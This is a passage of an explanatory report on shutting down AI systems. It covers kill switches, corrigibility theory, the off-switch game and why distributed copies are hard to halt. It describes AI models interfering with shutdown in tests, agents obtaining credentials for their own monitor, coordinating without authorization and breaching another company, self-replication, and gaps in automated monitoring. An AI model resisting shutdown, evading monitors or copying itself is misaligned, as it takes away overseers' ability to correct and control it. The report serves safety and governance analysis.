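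Chips already in use do not have these blocks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that enforcement in hardware will take longer than software methods, and says manufacturers would probably include it only if a regulation or treaty required them to. Enforcement through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would be faster, but Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single weak point. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposes the whole approach, arguing that such controls would make American chips more expensive and less competitive, and that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. Sharing the keys with other governments might ease the fear abroad, but it would also give those governments some control over the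 switch.

### What is the safe state of a half-finished task?

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Their designers decide in advance what state the plant should end up in, including which valves should be open and which closed. An abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, as Perez notes, so trained operators shut such plants down in a set order.

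The EU's AI Act adopts this idea, requiring that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Perez complains that the law does not explain what a safe state is. For a machine tool the answer is fairly clear. IEC 60204-1, an industrial standard that Perez cites, recognizes three ways to reach a safe state: cutting the power immediately, bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power, or bringing it to a controlled stop and leaving the power on.

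Each of these has an equivalent for the airline's assistant, and each can go wrong. Suppose the assistant is moving a passenger to another flight. It cancels the old booking, reserves a new seat, settles the fare difference and issues a ticket. If staff kill it after the first step, the passenger has no seat. If they let it finish its open cases and then cut its access, this passenger gets a ticket, but a passenger whose case involves the imaginary refund rule gets another bad refund. If they freeze it with its memory intact, a person can take over each case, but only if there are enough staff to handle several thousand frozen cases on a holiday weekend.

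In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) write that an AI agent that has done little outside its own computer could shut down by saving its state to disk and turning the power off, but that shutdown is harder for an agent that is constructing a building. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the order to stop.

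So part of the safe state has to exist outside the agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) cites a definition by Carey and Everitt that requires an agent to shut down whenever asked, to ensure that it is asked whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and never to cause harm by shutting down. The last condition depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. The airline could meet it for rebookings if its reservation system kept the old seat until the new ticket was issued. Staff could then stop the assistant at any moment, and every passenger would still have a seat. Perez reports that many agents now in use lack such safeguards.

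### Why almost any goal supplies a reason to avoid shutdown

So far this section has treated the AI system as passive, like a refinery. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, but that a sufficiently capable agent can work out how people would stop it and act to prevent them.

An agent can resist being switched off without fearing death. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If a machine has the goal of fetching coffee and can foresee the consequences of its actions, it will predict that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to keep itself switched on. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating digits of pi, because an agent is more likely to complete almost any task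 if it keeps running. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, since very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The reasoning also applies to repair, because an agent pursuing its present goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, even if it knows they meant to give it a different one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this argument proves less than people assume. An agent may have many goals, and staying on could advance one while violating another, such as respect for what people want. To predict what it will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each. Thorstad also observes that the argument usually appears in discussions of human extinction, where its proponents must show that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back most goals,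 so an agent that foresaw one would often have good reason to stop.

This second objection is less reassuring about everyday mistakes. A wrong refund doesn't threaten the refund agent's other goals, and an agent that has misunderstood the rules would not recognize the refund as a mistake. The airline is protected because its agent probably doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider its own off switch. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading models interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes after explicit instructions to allow it. The rates varied greatly with the model and the wording, and they do not show how common such behavior is in ordinary use.

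### The off-switch game

If a fixed goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself, perhaps developers should leave the agent unsure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this uncertainty would make a robot leave its off switch alone. The robot in the model aims to do whatever is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action, and it can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

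Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 20% probability to it being worth −20. Being off is worth 0. The human knows which case is true but makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

| Robot's choice | Contribution if the action is good (80%) | Contribution if it is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × −20 = −4 | 4 |
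| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 8 × (1 − *e*) | −4 × *e* | 8 − 12*e* |

With a perfect human, waiting is worth twice as much as acting. The human lets the good actions through and blocks the bad ones, so the robot loses nothing by leaving the switch connected and gains the human's information.

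If the human is wrong with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than the 4 from acting only when *e* is below 1/3. Waiting is worth 6.8 if the human is wrong 10% of the time, but only 2 if the human is wrong half the time. In the second case, the robot serves the human better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, but their robot also has less reason to defer to a human who errs more. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

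The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's judgment. Suppose it wrongly puts the chance of a good outcome at 98%. It then values acting now at 9.4 and waiting at 9.8 − 10.2*e*, where *e* is its estimate of how often the human errs, so it stops waiting once *e* exceeds about 4%. If it is certain the action is good, any chance of human error is enough to make it act without waiting. A 2025 reworking, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, similarly concludes that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

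A robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them, and this problem grows when it has more actions to choose from. Developers therefore cannot just maximize its uncertainty. In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

A more basic objection predates the off-switch game. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who build an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The programmers assume that if anything goes wrong, they can express their dissatisfaction and the agent will change course. Instead, the agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists attempts to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty covers what satisfies people, but not whether satisfaction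 is the right thing to maximize. Uncertainty helps when it covers the mistake the developers made, and they may not know which mistake that is.

### Corrigibility asks for more than shutdown

Soares and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a system that would have no reason to resist correction in the first place. They called such a system corrigible. The term covers accepting, and not working against, being changed or shut down by its operators. They set four minimum requirements:

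1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

An assistant could obey every order to shut down and still fail most of the requirements on this list. Suppose the airline's monitoring program crashed on Friday and the assistant noticed but told nobody. To save time, it also wrote a small script that pays out approved refunds overnight. On Saturday staff press the switch and the assistant stops immediately, but the script keeps paying refunds. If the assistant had met the third requirement, staff would have learned of the problem a day earlier, and if it had met the fourth,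 the script would have stopped when the assistant did.

Soares and colleagues tried to write down a goal that would produce this behavior, starting with shutdown alone. An obvious approach, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, can give it a reason to influence whether the button gets pressed. If its normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 50, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

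They then examined utility indifference, which adds compensation to the agent's score so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the simple incentive to interfere, but it fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Software that obeys the shutdown button would bring the agent's normal work to a value of 99. Software that ignores the button would save a little effort and bring it to 100, but the machines would keep moving if anyone pressed the button, which the shutdown goal scores at −1,000. If the button is pressed, the compensation restores each option to its normal value, which for the dangerous software means adding 1,100. The agent therefore chooses the dangerous software to gain one point, however bad the result of pressing the button would be.

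The method also rewards a form of cheating. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the "normal" value used to calculate its compensation for shutdown is 10, and the agent expects 10 either way. In a more serious setting, an agent like this might arrange to be shut down whenever its work went badly.

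They also didn't favor adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a system with a reason to deceive would look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

### Later work on the shutdown problem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the difficulty as theorems. The main one, which Thorstad goes through, assumes an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and does not care for its own sake whether it has tampered with its button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

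Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that has something disgusting in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it, but when its owner says to drop it, its preference changes and it obeys. A request to shut down could change an agent's preferences in the same way, both because the agent cares what people want and because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad accepts this but thinks that imperfect obedience is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

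Much like the off-switch game, this reply depends on the agent treating the request as evidence that it has made a mistake. An agent that is sure of itself, or has learned that its operators often press the button by accident, would give the request less weight. Thorstad's argument therefore works better as an objection to confident predictions of disaster than as a reason to assume that a deployed agent will cooperate.

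A 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar concerns situations unlike anything in an agent's training. They assume that all goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely, and for any goal that favors shutting down in the new situation, they can construct others that do not. Thorstad objects that models apply what they learned in one situation to others. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because nobody mentioned albino ones. The objection seems right about current models in general, but it leaves open how much they have learned about shutdown.

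Other researchers have tried to build agents that are indifferent to being stopped. Cullen and colleagues, developing Thornley's ideas, trained simple agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, but to collect as many coins as they could within a run of a given length. The agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that if pressing a button would extend the run from two steps to five, such an agent presses it only about half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer run offers. This would probably matter little to an airline that decides for itself how long its assistant runs, but it would matter more on a long project where the agent had to keep itself going.

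Conitzer explores a more radical proposal: make being shut down the agent's main goal and useful work its second. The agent sits inside two barriers, with a simple off button behind the inner one. That barrier is just weak enough that an agent with any ability dangerous enough to worry its developers could get through. The agent therefore does useful work unless it is capable enough to reach the button, in which case it turns itself off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend a similar scheme as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

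Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with the goal of being shut down might do harm so that people would switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks. One version of Conitzer's scheme might also reduce it, because the operators promise to shut the agent down once it has done a reasonable job, which gives it a better way to reach its goal than misbehaving. Conitzer is more troubled by what people would do after the agent had shut itself down. They might study what happened, or strengthen the inner barrier and start again, and after a few rounds the safeguard would be gone.

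### Switches that do not need the system's consent

Since nobody has a reliable way to make an agent cooperate with correction, Perez concludes that the switch should rest on controls the agent cannot alter. This is more feasible than the theory might suggest, because a model can only produce output. To send an email, it produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the email account carries out. An attempt to disable an off switch also needs a program to carry it out, and staff can stop that program by revoking its password or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends keeping the switch in a separate system outside the model's reasoning.

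An external off switch has to be truly separate from the agent it controls. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could also leave the switch untouched and persuade or deceive the staff who would order a shutdown, or falsify their monitoring so that they saw no reason to order one. An external switch works even if the agent refuses to stop, but the people who control it still need accurate information from a source independent of the agent.

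Agents can also shut down too readily. Perez describes a stranger who changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent deleted its files, handed over its administrator privileges and then shut down. An agent that complies this readily needs an off switch that verifies who is using it, and someone must first decide who is allowed to use it.

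## Why copies and distributed systems are hard to halt

When the airline's staff switch off their refund agent on Saturday afternoon, they still have to make sure no other copy is paying refunds. How hard that is depends on where copies can run and who controls the machines. The table separates five cases.

| Where the copies run | Who could stop them | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| One company's service, spread over many data centers | The company, from its own control system | The service restarts or moves its work after a partial stop |
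| Checkpoints and derived models inside one company | The company, if it knows what it has | A copy missing from the records keeps running |
| Agents on users' own machines | Each user, and also the developer if the agent relies on a hosted model | Many users don't know there is a problem |
| Published open weights | Each person or business running a copy | Nobody has a list of the copies, and anyone can make more |
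| Stolen or self-copying systems | The owner of each machine, once someone has found it | A thief, or the system itself, is hiding the copies |

A hosted service is usually the easiest to stop, even though it may have the most instances. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced that day that it was withdrawing the two models. Developers use the same control to retire old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) finds that the developer alone sets the notice period, which is six months for OpenAI's generally available models, 60 days for Anthropic's and as little as two weeks for previews.

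Inside a company, one model can exist as dozens of checkpoints, versions trained further for particular jobs, and compressed versions that cost less to run. The company has authority over all of them but may lose track of some, as OpenAI did with the checkpoint it found in late July.

An agent on a user's laptop consists of a model and a fairly small program that keeps track of the task and operates the tools. If the program sends each step to a hosted model, the developer can halt every such agent by refusing its requests, although any scripts the agent has already scheduled will still run. If the model is on the laptop too, the developer receives no requests and can't halt the agent this way.

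### Services that restart themselves

Engineers build large services to survive broken machines. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes systems hard to shut down, notes that software engineers consider it a devastating criticism of a design to say that it has a single point of failure. They even plan for someone pulling out a power cable. In a typical arrangement, the airline's assistant would recover from a local stop like this:

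1. A manager program holds a target, such as 200 running instances.
2. It checks every few seconds how many instances respond.
3. If staff kill ten of them, or a whole data center goes dark, the count falls below 200 and the manager starts replacements, in another region if necessary.
4. Another program, which directs traffic, stops sending passengers to the dead instances and sends them to the live ones.
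5. Unfinished tasks return to a queue, and other instances pick them up.

None of these programs can distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. Handing a stopped instance's task to a replacement can even add to the harm. If an instance stops after paying a refund but before recording it, the task may stay in the queue, and the replacement may pay the refund again.

A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* describes the same difficulty in finance, where trading and settlement systems must always be available. If the authorities close one data center, an application running across several may only slow down. Instructions it has already passed to other services will still go through. The article recommends that firms keep an inventory of where their AI systems run and what they depend on, and that operators be able to freeze task queues as well as disable the model.

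These features mostly cause trouble when people try to stop a service one machine at a time. Someone with access to the manager program can set the target to zero, and the manager will shut down the instances. The airline's staff would also have to freeze the queue and make sure no backup site had its own manager with its own target.

### The arithmetic of stopping every copy

Suppose searchers have a probability *q* of finding and stopping any given copy, regardless of whether they stop the others. The probability of stopping two copies is then *q* × *q*, and the probability of stopping all *n* copies is *q* to the power *n*.

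| Chance of stopping each copy | All of 10 copies | All of 100 copies | All of 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they will miss five out of 500 on average. This may be tolerable for the refund agent, since the five remaining instances would do about 1% of the original damage and staff could keep looking. A missed copy matters far more if it can do catastrophic harm on its own or make more copies.

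With a shared control point, stopping one instance is no longer independent of stopping the others. If a single command to stop every instance works 99% of the time, the chance of stopping all 500 is 99%, and it would be the same for 5,000. Instances of a hosted service are therefore much easier to halt than the same number of scattered copies.

Most real systems combine instances that a single command can stop with others that must be stopped separately. Suppose the airline has 5,000 instances behind one command, plus a forgotten backup server and four test machines that staff must find separately. Stopping everything now takes six shutdowns, and if each has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.99 to the power 6, or about 94%. The five stray machines add far more to the risk than the other 5,000 instances, so the airline would gain more by finding and removing them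 before an incident than by building a faster command.

Independence can also fail in a less helpful way when the records omit an entire region, because searchers will probably miss every copy there. The formula then underestimates both the chance of finding every copy and the number that remain when a search fails.

### When the copies make more copies

So far the number of copies has been fixed. Now suppose that defenders remove a share *d* of the copies each day, and that each copy they miss then makes *b* new ones on average. Each day the number of copies changes by a factor of

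(1 − *d*) × (1 + *b*)

The number of copies falls only if the factor it is multiplied by each day is below 1. If defenders remove 30% of copies a day and each survivor makes 0.2 new ones, the factor is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, so the number drops by 16% a day. If each survivor makes 0.5 new ones, the factor is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so the number grows by 5% a day despite the removals.

If the number of copies were multiplied by 0.84 each day, it would take about 40 days to fall from 1,000 to one. If the defenders then stopped looking and each copy still made 0.2 new ones a day, there would be 1,000 again in about 38 days. With so few copies at the start, luck matters more than averages, and the last copy might disappear because somebody happened to replace the computer. For the first week or two, there would be only a handful of copies and little for anyone to notice.

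Defenders can raise *d* by finding copies faster, or lower *b* by leaving them fewer places to go. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes lowering *b* as the main way to halt anything that spreads, and adds that people often end up waiting for the spread to end on its own or learning to live with it. The essay also points out that a system can multiply without copying itself, because people can easily copy software too.

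### Conficker, six years on

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. Security researchers first detected it in November 2008. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) followed the clean-up using records of infected machines from February 2009 to September 2014.

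The worm did have a shared control point. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new internet domains for instructions. The attackers needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block or register all 250. A working group that included Microsoft, domain registries and academic researchers mostly managed this, but small mistakes on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers update some machines to a version that used 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates directly between machines. Even so, the attackers lost most of the network early in 2009 and later abandoned it.

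Taking control of Conficker's network did not stop the worm, because the worm needed no instructions to spread. In most countries the number of infected machines kept rising until around the end of 2010, when Conficker had apparently run out of vulnerable machines. The number then fell by a median of 37% a year across the 62 countries in the study. At that rate, a 90% drop takes almost five years. Six years after the working group took control, nearly a million machines were still infected.

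Some countries had set up national centers to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the speed of the clean-up. Providers may have decided that a worm that no one controlled any more was not worth the expense. If so, they overlooked the risk that a machine with Conficker was also open to other attackers. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records, although a stricter day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6%.

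Conficker is the closest precedent for a harmful agent on users' own machines, and it suggests that containing such an agent could take months and removing it many years. Conficker ran unnoticed on ordinary office computers, whereas a large AI model would take up much of a machine's memory and slow it down, giving owners more reason to investigate. But a capable agent might invent new ways to avoid removal, which Conficker could not do once its creators had gone.

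### Taking back a published model

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had offered it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching hosting services for "WizardLM" could have missed it.

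The incident shows how quickly weights spread, but it is weaker evidence of how a determined recall would go, because nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Civitai, a site where people share AI models, had a stronger reason to act. Under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to generate pictures of particular real people, which some people had used to make pornography of their subjects without consent. It gave uploaders a short period of notice before removing the models. Users organized an archive on the chat service Discord, and 404 Media later found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The notice was fair to uploaders, but it also gave people time to copy the models.

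Respectable users also keep withdrawn material in circulation. DukeMTMC was a set of surveillance videos of people on Duke University's campus, recorded without their consent and widely used in research on tracking people. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that it was taken down on June 2, 2019, after press coverage, but that copies and datasets derived from it remained freely available. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study that found researchers had used DukeMTMC and another withdrawn dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, hundreds of times in papers published months after the datasets were withdrawn. These researchers had published their names and methods, so they would have been much easier to reach than someone running a model in private.

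Some people now archive models so that nobody can withdraw them. A post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, *LibreAGI* (2026), describes a members-only archive that distributes models through BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also share it with others. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when the archive has only one copy of it. On November 30, 2026, the archive listed 33 items, 23 of which were models altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. All the original repositories were still available on Hugging Face the next day, so the archive was a precaution that had not yet been tested. A similar site, Pirate Face, advertises links that "can never be taken down". It cannot guarantee this, because a BitTorrent link works only while someone is still sharing the file, but popular models may well have enough volunteers.

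A platform that wants to remove a model also needs to find the models built from it. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that AI models have nothing comparable to the mature tools programmers use to trace dependencies between ordinary software packages. It also reports that people who reuse models want developers to be required to disclose which models theirs were built from. Such a requirement would help more with careless uploaders than with those who want to hide a model's origin.

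Even incomplete removal has some value, because many people will use whatever is easiest to find. But platforms have not always done it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it was hosting more than 6,500 that uploaders had labeled as uncensored or stripped of their safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can still use export controls after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

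### How much does the hardware limit help?

A copy of a model's weights does nothing until someone runs it, and the largest models need equipment that few people own. This is the best reason to think that the arithmetic above exaggerates the danger. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need seven of these chips. A thief could hide the file on a cheap disk but would need a specialized server to run it at a useful speed. Such servers are expensive, and their owners usually monitor their use, so there are fewer places to run a copy unnoticed.

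The limit is much looser for smaller models. The 33 items in the LibreAGI archive totaled about 936 gigabytes, an average of 28 gigabytes each, and a well-equipped desktop computer can run a model of that size. The archive is a narrow sample, since 30 of the items come from Alibaba's Qwen family and some are compressed, but it shows that people are preserving models they can run at home.

Models of this size are less capable than the best ones, though it is not clear how much that matters for any given kind of harm. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". Kurtz sells protection against attacks, so he has an interest in saying so. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze the July intrusion is better evidence. Hugging Face is an AI company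 with more hardware than most, but it is not one of the few laboratories that train the most advanced models. In 2026, then, hardware limits where the largest models can run, but thousands of businesses and many individuals can run useful smaller ones.

The limit also does little to restrict the program that operates an agent, which can run almost anywhere and use a model running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues caution that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up again faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. If all the copies of the program depend on one hosted model, the model's developer can still stop them together, unless they can switch to an open-weight model on a rented server.

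Published tests of whether a model could arrange all this by itself are getting old. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves on a computer they already had access to. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models could do many of the separate tasks needed to spread but did not yet pose a credible threat of spreading unaided. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what current models can do. Neither result shows that a model has spread this way outside a test.

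### Last resorts against a global system

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, starts from a much worse situation, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. He considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. He therefore leaves out the more local steps that would come first, such as cutting power to particular data centers.

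One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and might damage the electronics the system runs on. A single explosion would deliver a strong pulse to only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The effect is also very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. The pulses could also wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for a first strike.

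Another option is to shut down the internet so that the copies cannot spread or coordinate. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those providers are outside the United States, and they would have to act at the same time.
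- **Domain names.** Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers that computers rely on to turn names into numerical addresses. With these servers off, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. An AI system could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

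Each method would also disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. Even if one worked, existing copies would keep running, and people would have to track them down without the internet.

The last option is to fight the system with specialized AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete its copies. In the arithmetic of copying, the vermin would lower *b* and the hunters would raise *d*. The hunters would have an advantage in computing power, since their operators could give them whole data centers while the rogue system would have only what it could find on scattered machines. But they might need so much independence to succeed that people could no longer control them. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but he admits that the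 rogue system might find it and use it to shut them down.

He thinks specialized AI is more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three can be relied on. He puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning with other countries beforehand so that many local and national shutdowns can happen quickly and together. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge would require both broader switches and more coordination. Vermeer told Hall that local action could be enough for the incidents that have happened so far.

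## Noticing a failure and deciding whether to stop the system

An off switch does nothing until somebody decides to use it, and by then most of the harm may already have happened. If a system does harm at a steady rate, the harm before the halt is

rate of harm × (time to notice + time to trace + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the airline's assistant pays out $2,000 an hour in refunds under the imaginary rule, and nobody notices for a week. Staff then need six hours to trace the payments to the assistant, two hours to decide what to do, and one minute to switch it off.

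| Step | Time | Refunds wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 7 days | $336,000 |
| Trace | 6 hours | $12,000 |
| Decide | 2 hours | $4,000 |
| Stop | 1 minute | $33 |

An instant off switch would save the airline $33. An accountant who checked the refunds every morning might catch the problem within a day, which would save $288,000.

The speed of the switch matters more when harm is very fast and detection is automatic. If an agent is corrupting records at a cost of $100,000 a minute, and a monitor automatically triggers the switch after five seconds, a switch that takes a minute to work accounts for over 90% of the loss. Engineers are right to want faster switches for systems like that. Delay also costs more when harm grows. If the damage is $1,000 on the first day and doubles daily, the first seven days cost $127,000 in total and the eighth alone costs $128,000.

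Airline staff can also disconnect the refund tool as soon as somebody sees the pattern and look for the cause afterwards, so that the six hours of tracing don't delay the disconnection. However, they will sometimes disconnect a tool that was working properly.

### How failures come to light

Automated monitoring can detect a failure within seconds, but it misses many. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring for the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. Over ten trials, it caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching any given attack on each trial would miss only about 11% of attacks in all ten trials. Anthropic's missed half, so it must have had blind spots. Running it more often would not remove them, but a different detection method might catch what it missed.

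Staff notice things that no monitor was set up to detect, but this helps only if they know whom to tell. In May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage still had not heard about it.

Users are good at spotting failures that show on the screen. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because its answers had become too flattering. Anyone chatting with the model could see that, but a security monitor would have had no reason to flag it. Users are less reliable when an error benefits them or happens out of view. A passenger who receives an undeserved refund from an airline's AI assistant is unlikely to complain, and may not discover until the day of the flight that the assistant also canceled the booking.

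Victims outside the company often have the least information about what went wrong. Hugging Face worked out that AI agents had attacked it but could not tell whose they were. A passenger turned away at the gate would not even know that an AI system was involved.

Outside researchers look for faults deliberately. Researchers at Amazon found the method of bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards that led to the US government's order in June 2026. Anthropic has since opened a program for researchers to submit such methods and is setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. Journalists tend to get involved later, but they can put pressure on an organization that has left a known problem alone, as press coverage did with the DukeMTMC surveillance videos.

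### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI rewrote its procedure for alerts after the July incident. Its monitors are AI systems that examine an agent's written reasoning, the tools it uses and the sequence of its actions. Before July, OpenAI had used them mainly on its internal coding agents. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. The OpenAI technical report sets out what should happen when a monitor finds something:

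1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from when the activity surfaces.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. Those people may end the experiment.
3. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody responds within a short time, software will end the test by itself. OpenAI is still building this part.

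The important change is that when people are unsure whether to stop a run, it now pauses unless somebody finds a reason to let it continue. Previously, it would have kept running. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

On June 27, responders knew that the alarm was real but misjudged how much it mattered, and they let the test run continue. A rule about false alarms would not necessarily have prevented this mistake.

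OpenAI's planned severity levels address that kind of mistake more directly. They are meant to specify which behaviors staff must escalate and how to respond at each level. OpenAI's examples include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and defeating another company's security controls. The agents had done at least the first two by June 27. OpenAI also plans to decide which teams must join a response and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. In August these were still plans, and OpenAI had not named the decision-makers.

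OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that calculation after learning what the agents had done, so the next incident will be a fairer test. The 30-minute rule also covers internal research, where a needless pause wastes some computing and inconveniences a few researchers, whereas an airline or a hospital would lose more from one.

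### When is an alarm good enough to act on?

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping now would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

so the threshold is *p* = *C*/*H*. If stopping costs a tenth of the harm it would avoid, operators should act once they think there is more than a 10% chance that the alarm is real. *H* covers only harm still to come. The refunds already paid are gone whatever the airline decides, though they do help staff to estimate how fast it is losing money.

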